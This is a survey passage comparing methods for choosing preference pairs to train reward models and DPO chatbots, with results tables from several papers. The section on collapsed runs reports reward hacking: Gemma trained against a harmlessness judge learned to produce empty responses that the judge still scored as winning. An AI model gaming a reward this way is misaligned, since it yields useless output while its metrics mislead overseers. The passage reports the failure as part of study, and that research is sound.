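Singhal and colleagues ran ablations of AERO on the smaller Llama model. When they sent the same proportion of prompts to the labeller but picked them at random, the system learned less per label in all three runs. This is the best evidence that disagreement identifies prompts worth asking about. Removing the filter for close pairs made little difference. Also labelling the ensemble's less confident pairs raised the number of labels to about 38,000 without improving the result.

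Always sending the 46% of prompts with the highest vote entropy, which was AERO's own average share, worked almost as well as its automatic threshold. In single runs with other fixed shares, the labeller preferred the trained model to the original 66.2% of the time when 15% of prompts were sent (10,400 labels) and 66.8% when 65% were sent (39,800 labels). The automatic threshold did less well, with a win rate of 63.8% to 64.6% after about 27,000 labels.

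Almost four times as many labels therefore improved the result by only 0.6 percentage points, which is within the likely variation between runs. Most of AERO's labels seem to have been unnecessary in this task. The only random control used the same proportion of prompts as AERO, so it doesn't show whether selecting by disagreement would still beat random selection when the labeller sees only 15% of prompts.

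In an audit of 6,381 of the labels that AERO generated itself, the labeller agreed with only 76.4%, even though these were the pairs the ensemble was most confident about. If the reward heads share a mistake about a prompt, AERO never sends that prompt to the labeller while they remain unanimous. The language model then trains on the mistake, and the heads can correct it only through what they learn from other prompts.

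## ActiveUltraFeedback: uncertain pairs against pairs with a wide quality gap

A labelled pair of responses can train a reward model or, through DPO, a language model directly. Most experiments on choosing pairs have tested only one of these uses. ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze et al.) compared nine ways of choosing pairs for both uses, and their ranking differed between the two. A language model labelled all the pairs.

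### Thirty responses to every prompt

For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families write one response each. The models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. An ensemble of 20 small reward heads then scores every response. The heads share a frozen language model that other researchers had already trained as a reward model. If r is the average of the heads' predictions for a response and σ is their standard deviation, the system works with two bounds:

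lower = r − βσ, upper = r + βσ

where β is 1 or 2. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses and the labeller compares them. After every 64 prompts, the heads train again on the answers collected so far.

Qwen 3 235B labelled the pairs by rating each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average rating became the preferred one. Each rating was an average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability Qwen gave to each, which could separate responses that would otherwise have tied.

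After about 60,000 prompts, Melikidze and colleagues used the finished data to train two new models, both starting from an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. One was a reward model, which they tested on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The other was a chatbot trained with DPO, which they tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.

### The delta learning hypothesis

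Two of the nine rules aim to select pairs with a wide gap in quality. They draw on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a model can improve by learning to prefer one response to another even if neither is better than what it already writes. On this view, the difference between the responses indicates how the model should change.

Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a toy experiment. A small Llama model normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. When they fine-tuned it to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it wrote 81.1.

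They then trained Tulu 3 to prefer the responses of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those of one with 1.5 billion. No labeller compared the responses, because the larger model's response was always treated as better. Tulu's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

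Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier that learns from two teachers. Moving the classifier towards the better teacher and away from the worse one improves it, even if it is already better than both, as long as the teachers' mistakes do not reinforce its own too strongly.

### DRTS and DeltaUCB

Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response within its bounds and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws new rewards and picks the response with the lowest, repeating this step if it gets the same response again. Each comparison therefore combines a reward-maximising query with a reward-minimising one.

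DeltaUCB, named after the upper confidence bound, picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin. It maximises

upper(y) − lower(y′) = (r(y) − r(y′)) + β(σ(y) + σ(y′))

A pair therefore scores highly if the predicted gap is wide, with a bonus for uncertainty about either response.

With β = 1, the five invented responses from the earlier chatbot example have these bounds:

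| Response | Lower bound | Predicted reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| D | −5 | −3 | −1 |
| E | −5 | −3 | −1 |

Infomax still picks D and E, and double Thompson sampling still picks A and C. DeltaUCB picks C and either D or E, a possible gap of 7.5. DRTS also picks D or E as the worse response and pairs it with A three times out of four and with C otherwise.

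The answers to these questions are easy to predict, as with AERO's choice in the same example. DRTS and DeltaUCB choose pairs that should make good training data, even if the answers provide little information.

### Gains for DPO and for reward models

The table shows gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks. The starting model averaged 0.506 on those benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average ratings of the responses in each pair.

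| How the pair was chosen | Gain from DPO | Reward model's gain | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best of four random responses, with one of the others | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
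| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

Melikidze and colleagues conclude from the variation between repeated runs that a difference is real if it is at least 0.008 for DPO or 0.02 for reward models. By this standard, Infomax was clearly worse than random selection for DPO. For reward models it was better by 0.019, just below the threshold. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random selection for both uses, while DRTS and DeltaUCB were better for both.

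AlpacaEval 2 strongly influences the DPO averages, but the pattern holds without it. The average gain is then 0.083 for DRTS, 0.036 for random selection and 0.016 for Infomax. The wide-gap rules also needed fewer labels, as 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs trained a better DPO model than 60,000 random pairs.

However, the best DPO result came from the fixed pair of Qwen models, which needed no labels. A labeller may be unnecessary if DPO is the only aim and the prompts are ordinary. It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed to the results of DRTS and DeltaUCB, because the experiment has no control that simply takes the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The nearest equivalent, which used the judge's ratings of all 30 responses, did about as well.

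### Why DPO learns little from close pairs

DPO's training rule shows why it learns less from two similar responses. At the start of training, the update from one pair is proportional to

φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)

where φ(y) is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make response y more probable. If the two responses are similar, these directions largely cancel out, and whatever remains may reflect accidental differences in wording.

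Infomax also works poorly with DPO because its preferred responses had an average rating of 3.67, barely higher than the 3.56 of the rejected responses in random pairs, so the model learned to write more like mediocre text. The rejected responses from double Thompson sampling were excellent, and DPO taught the model to avoid them. Geng and colleagues saw similar harm when they paired responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with responses from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Training made both the preferred and the rejected responses less probable and left the model worse than before.

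*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and that making the rejected one worse adds little once there is enough contrast. We can test this with the table, because DRTS and the best-of-four rule chose preferred responses of the same average quality. DRTS paired them with much worse responses and gained 0.127, while the best-of-four rule gained 0.036. Either the best-of-four rule's gap of 0.94 was not enough contrast, or the kind of response that DRTS rejected also mattered. Geng and colleagues found that gains levelled off beyond a gap of about 0.55, but their ratings came from a different judge.

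Melikidze and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the pool of responses. When they restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest language models, its DPO gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. A selection rule can't pick a pair with a wide quality gap if all the candidates are good. This may be one reason active selection gained so little in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where one chatbot wrote all the candidates.

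In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the rejected responses. They trained language models to write code, using correct programs as the preferred responses and programs that failed a unit test as the rejected ones. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems when the rejected programs came from a model of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a one-billion-parameter model. The experiment used no judge model, so it is good evidence that near misses are not the most useful examples for DPO. Every rejected program was wrong, so correctness alone can't explain the result. They also found that rejected programs worked better if the model being trained was unlikely to write them.

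Close pairs can still be useful with a different training method. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided pairs into three groups by the gap between their ratings, which language models had assigned. DPO worked worse as the gap narrowed. But using DPO on the wide-gap pairs and then fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred responses from the close pairs worked better than DPO alone.

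A wider quality gap is not always better. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) got the best results when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average reward, rather than when it was the worst available. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on mathematics problems and found that a wider gap between the two source models hardly helped with mathematics but did help with science and code.

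Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) report a result that seems to contradict all this. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and beat five other selection methods, for both DPO and reward models. Their gap is the difference in implicit reward according to a model already trained with DPO, not a difference in judged quality. They also count negative gaps as the smallest, so their selection starts with pairs that this model ranks the wrong way round. Many of those may be clear mistakes rather than near-ties. The method requires a label for which response won, so it can be used to filter labelled data but not to choose which pairs to show a person.

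### What a reward model needs

A reward model only scores responses, so it can still learn from a pair of poor ones what makes one less bad. This may be why Infomax's pairs were much more useful for reward models than for DPO. Double Thompson sampling seldom chose poor responses, so its reward model had few to learn from. Double Thompson sampling beat Infomax in the 2024 chatbot experiment, but there the reward model only had to pick the best of many drafts, whereas RewardBench 2 tests a wider range of judgements.

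Variety also seems to matter more for reward models. The fixed Qwen pair had a wider gap than random pairs but produced by far the worst reward model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how this can happen. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p of the larger model's responses and a share q of the smaller model's, a classifier that looks only at that feature identifies the preferred response with accuracy

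1/2 + |p − q|/2

For example, if 80% of the larger model's responses contain bullet points and 30% of the smaller model's do, a reward model can pick out the larger model's response with 75% accuracy from bullet points alone. Adding more prompts doesn't weaken this shortcut. With the same two Qwen models, Curci and colleagues found that the larger one wrote the longer response 81% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of judging the response itself.

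They expected this to harm DPO too, and in their experiments fixed pairs did worse than judged responses from many models. That conflicts with ActiveUltraFeedback, where the fixed pair did very well with DPO. They trained different models and did not use AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which ActiveUltraFeedback's fixed pair gained most. But even on the other three benchmarks, that pair's average gain was 0.077, about twice that of random selection.

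Reward models also differ in ways that average scores don't show. The project page for *ActiveUltraFeedback* breaks down the RewardBench 2 results by category. Infomax scored highest on factuality and safety, while DeltaUCB scored highest on keeping to the topic and handling equally good answers. These are single runs, and category scores vary more than the average does.

These results do not show that Infomax chose badly for its own ensemble. It picked pairs on which 20 heads built on an existing reward model disagreed, but the reward model in the test was trained from an ordinary chatbot. The new model may have needed pairs that Infomax passed over because the ensemble had already learned to judge them.

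### Repeat runs, other prompts and other optimisers

The wide-gap rules have a much more reliable advantage for DPO than for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the DPO gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random pairs.

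Tuning may explain part of this fall. For each active rule, the researchers tried up to 12 combinations of ensemble settings and kept the best for each use, judged by the same kinds of test they report. Random selection had no ensemble settings to tune. If all 12 combinations were equally good, the best score would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. That is 0.04 for DRTS, enough to account for its fall, but only about 0.02 for DeltaUCB, which fell by 0.057. Tuning could also explain Infomax's lead of 0.019.

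Results were similar on three other collections of prompts. For DPO, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection on all three, while Infomax did worse than random selection each time. For reward models, Infomax beat random selection by 0.021 and 0.031 on two collections but scored 0.054 lower on the other. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all three, by 0.023 to 0.039, which is some evidence that its advantage for reward models is real but small.

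Some of the DPO results do not hold for similar training methods. Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO, which maximises how often the model's responses beat those of a fixed model, and SimPO, which adjusts the implicit reward for length. The table shows average gains on the same four benchmarks.

| How the pair was chosen | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
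| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With IPO, double Thompson sampling matched random selection and DeltaUCB, so narrow gaps between good responses are not always harmful. With SimPO, DRTS beat random selection by only 0.015, about one standard deviation between runs. Random pairs with SimPO did better than any selection rule with DPO, so the choice of training method mattered at least as much as the choice of pairs. However, random selection needed large data sets to reach these scores, while DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer labels. Infomax was the worst of the five with every training method, and with IPO the model trained on its pairs solved almost no mathematics problems.

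All these comparisons depend on the judge's decisions, which agreed with people's preferences 62.7% of the time in a separate check. The judge was also one of the 30 models that wrote responses, and seven others were from the same Qwen family, so any bias towards its own style would have affected which responses won. The wide-gap rules might have a larger advantage with human labellers, because Infomax and double Thompson sampling select more pairs of almost equal quality, which the judge could rank consistently but people often can't.

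## Random selection as a rival in language-model training

In ActiveUltraFeedback, random pairs trained a better chatbot through DPO than pairs chosen by Infomax or double Thompson sampling, but rules that chose pairs with a wide gap in quality did better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), tests another rule of this kind, but with all the candidate responses written by the chatbot being trained. The rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs. Reward models and language models supplied all the labels.

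### Unpredictable prompts and wide margins

The experiments use online DPO, so the chatbot writes new responses after each update. The active rule selects pairs in two steps:

1. It keeps the prompts for which the chatbot's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as −(1/M) Σ log π(yₘ | x), where y₁ to y_M are M responses to prompt x and π is the probability that the chatbot gives to each.
2. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, it picks the ones with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

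Neither step measures ensemble disagreement. A request for a poem has high entropy because the chatbot could write many different poems, even if it has learned exactly which ones people like. A large difference in implicit reward means the chatbot already predicts the answer confidently, which is nearly the opposite of what Infomax selects for. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about choosing questions by ensemble disagreement.

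### No consistent gain

Oh and colleagues trained four chatbots, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges were DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Beaver, which was trained for safety; Skywork, a strong reward model; and three sizes of GPT-5.

The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained chatbot's response to one from the same chatbot before DPO. The change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks shows whether training damaged the chatbot's general ability. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs, and the table shows only some of the 27 combinations of task, judge and chatbot.

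| Task | Judge | Chatbot | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen, 7 billion | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama, 3 billion | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
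| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma, 2 billion | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama, 3 billion | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, a split that could easily arise by chance if the two methods were equally good. But it had the higher win rate in all six combinations with the GPT-5 judges, which were the best judges, so active selection looks worse than random selection there. In the three of these six that used the 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the chatbot was about as good after training with active selection as before.

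One possible reason is that DPO scales each update by how wrong the chatbot's prediction was. If the chatbot gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, the update has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a pair it scores equally. Pairs with a wide margin in implicit reward therefore change the chatbot little unless it has ranked them wrongly. The wide gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback, by contrast, came from a separate reward model, so the chatbot had not necessarily learned them yet.

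### Runs that collapsed

The strongest evidence for active selection comes from Gemma on the harmlessness task. With the Beaver judge, Gemma's general ability fell by 9.55 points on average in the random runs and rose by 0.06 in the active ones. The random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which suggests that one of the three runs lost about 28 points and the others hardly changed.

In an example from Oh and colleagues, Gemma collapsed with this judge. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. This is reward hacking, since an empty response is harmless but useless. The win rate was still above 70%, so it would not have revealed the collapse on its own.

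Active selection did not reliably prevent such collapses. General ability fell by more than nine points on average in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three of the 27 with active selection. If each of these averages reflects one bad run in three, as the standard deviations suggest, 6 of 81 random runs and 3 of 81 active runs collapsed. These are too few collapses to show that active selection is safer.

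### Are the candidates varied or too similar?

Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-pretrained chatbot's own responses are already varied and informative, so random pairs provide most of what it needs to learn. On this view, DPO mainly adjusts the chatbot's style, and any broad sample of comparisons shows which style the judge prefers.

ActiveUltraFeedback suggests a different explanation, that responses from a single chatbot are too similar in quality for a selection rule to find a wide gap. Adding responses from much weaker chatbots to the candidates would help to decide between these explanations. Active selection should then do better than random selection if the similarity in quality was the reason random pairs did well, but should still gain nothing if the reason was that the candidates were already informative. The experiments did not try this. They also did not test whether making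 the candidates less varied, for instance by including many near-copies, hurts random selection more than active selection.

They also tested only one active rule and reported results only from the end of training, so they could not show whether that rule reached the same quality with fewer answers. They did not test chatbots with 70 billion parameters or more, which might behave differently.

A different rule has had better results with online DPO. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, score a pair by

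√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

where d is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards. A gradient is the direction in which the chatbot's weights would have to move to raise a reward. V records the directions covered by the pairs already selected. If V is 9 along one direction and 1 along another, a new pair with a d of length 1 scores 0.33 along the well-covered direction and 1 along the other. The score therefore treats lack of coverage as uncertainty, and it falls for similar pairs even within a batch. Lin and colleagues report that it beat existing selection methods with several language models and data sets.

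### What selection costs

In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the chatbot took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long, because active selection requires generating a pool of candidates and calculating their entropies and margins.

How much this extra computing time matters depends on who answers. If a cycle collects 64 answers, the batch size in these experiments, the active rule adds about 2.7 seconds of computing per answer. With an automatic judge, that could be most of the total time per answer. If a person took five minutes over each comparison, as Gleave and Irving assumed for summaries, it would add less than 1%. A method that needed even a few percent fewer answers could then be worthwhile, but the experiments did not show that this one needs fewer.

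The methods also differ in how much computation they need. ActiveDPO needs a gradient for every candidate response, and a full gradient has one number for each of the language model's weights. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to, for example, 8,192 numbers. Methods that train a small reward model on top of a fixed language model can be much faster.

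### Prompts whose responses differ in quality

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, also choose prompts for DPO, but they look for differences in quality instead of unpredictable wording. For each prompt, the chatbot writes five responses and one fixed reward model scores them. If pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability that response i beats response j, the preference variance is

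the average of (pᵢⱼ − ½)² over all pairs of different responses

It is zero if all the responses have the same reward, and it can't exceed 0.25.

Preference variance measures how much one reward model's predictions vary between pairs of responses, whereas ensemble disagreement measures how much several models' predictions vary for the same pair. Despite its name, preference variance is therefore not a measure of uncertainty. If every model in an ensemble scores one response far below the rest, disagreement is close to zero but preference variance is high. If half the models score one response far higher and half score the other far higher, disagreement is high, but the average scores of the two responses may be equal, which gives a preference variance of zero.

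The usual alternative is to choose prompts by reward gap, the difference in reward between the best and worst responses. Suppose the rewards for one prompt are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −10, and for another they are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Choosing by reward gap favours the prompt with one terrible response (10 against 8), while choosing by preference variance favours the prompt with a wide range of responses (0.20 against 0.10). Preference variance takes every pair of responses into account and barely rises once the gap within a pair is large, so a single mistaken score affects it less.

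Guo and colleagues give a proof that the DPO update for a prompt is no larger than a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated using probabilities from the implicit reward. The proof has a gap, because it averages over pairs without regard to which response the labeller preferred. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so the preference variance is zero and the bound would rule out any update, yet DPO can learn from its first labelled pair. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

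In the main experiments, a reward model selected the prompts and also labelled the responses, marking its highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and its lowest-scoring one as rejected. Training used half of the prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the half with the highest preference variance beat training on a random half in all four combinations of chatbot and data set, by 0.2 to 3.4 points after adjusting for length. It also beat training on the half with the largest reward gaps in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The standard error of each score was typically one to two points, so the consistency of the leads is better evidence than any single lead.

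Another experiment used the labels that come with UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and responses. Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but GPT-4 produced them. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the whole collection. The experiment had no control trained on a random 10%, so the result may show only that a tenth of the labels was enough, as AERO's experiments with small numbers of labels also suggest.

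### Covering more with each batch

Active selection has a better record against its rivals when the labels train a reward model. Shen and colleagues apply their Fisher-information score to a whole batch by maximising

the determinant of Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where p is a pair's predicted preference and d is now the difference between the two responses' representations in the reward model's last hidden layer. This is known as D-optimal design. The determinant is large when the batch provides information about many different features.

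Suppose there are only two features, length and politeness, and each pair differs by 1 in one of them. Two pairs that both differ in length give a determinant of zero, because they provide no information about politeness. One pair of each kind gives 0.0625 if both predictions are 0.5. If the prediction for the politeness pair is 0.95 instead, the determinant falls to 0.012, because the answer for that pair is already almost certain.

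Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using three language models, prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and labels from other reward models. In each round, a method could choose from 20,000 randomly drawn pairs. The tests measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt and picked the best one. Over five runs, two versions of D-optimal design gave better and more stable results than the other methods, which included uncertainty sampling, choosing pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, and a batch version of mutual information.

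Retraining the reward model on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes, and selection was fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits. The system could therefore use small batches, which improved the results further. Performance also improved when the labeller compared responses to different prompts, such as one about cooking and one about tax. A reward model can make these comparisons easily because it scores each response separately. People might find them strange, and the experiment did not test whether people could make them reliably.

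### Early coverage and late uncertainty

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that designs based on coverage waste answers on pairs whose winner is already clear. Their aim is a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair. For each pair, they estimate the margin, meaning the difference in reward, and a confidence interval around it. Their score is

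(half the width of the interval) − (size of the estimated margin)

The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, which means that either response could still be the better one. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pair | Estimated margin | Half-width | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

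The combined score picks B. Selecting by the width alone would choose A, although its winner is clear, and uncertainty sampling would choose C, whose margin is closest to zero but already well measured.

Ensemble variance makes a similar correction when it is computed from predicted preferences instead of rewards. If two reward models predict margins of 4 and 8, both give the same response at least a 98% chance of winning, so their preferences hardly differ. Margins of −1 and 1 are closer together, but they give chances of 27% and 73%, so the variance is much larger.

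In theory, the combined score could need far fewer answers than a width-based rule. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a margin of 1 except for one with a small margin ε, which takes roughly 1/ε² answers to settle. A width-based rule keeps selecting all the pairs until the hardest one is settled, so it needs about d/ε² answers. The combined score stops selecting each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The calculation assumes that the same pair can be shown repeatedly and get a fresh answer each time.

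Zhao and Jun tested the combined score on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where people had already chosen between pairs of responses. The system revealed these choices in batches of 50 and trained a linear reward model on a fixed version of Gemma. Over 50 runs, the combined score was consistently more accurate than the other methods, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then made little progress, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up with the combined score.

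The pattern makes sense because the system needs reasonable estimates of the margins before it can identify which pairs are close. Until then, spreading the questions out is more useful, as novelty-seeking queries were in the early rounds of ReQueST's MNIST task. According to Zhao and Jun, D-optimal design later stalled because it chooses pairs without using the answers. Shen and colleagues' version may have avoided this because retraining changed the last hidden layer, so earlier answers affected which pairs counted as different.

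The reward models also picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. The combined score had the best average at all three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals for its leads included zero. Better accuracy on pairs improved the chosen responses only modestly, and Zhao and Jun did not use the reward models to train a chatbot.

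They also ran an artificial test with simulated answers and a more elaborate algorithm for planning how to divide the questions among the pairs. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had large margins and 40 had small ones. The small-margin pairs all shared one direction apart from the true reward direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these pairs and neglected the other directions. Even after 20,000 answers, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. The test was especially hard on uncertainty sampling, but it shows that the method can keep selecting close calls while easier questions remain unsettled.
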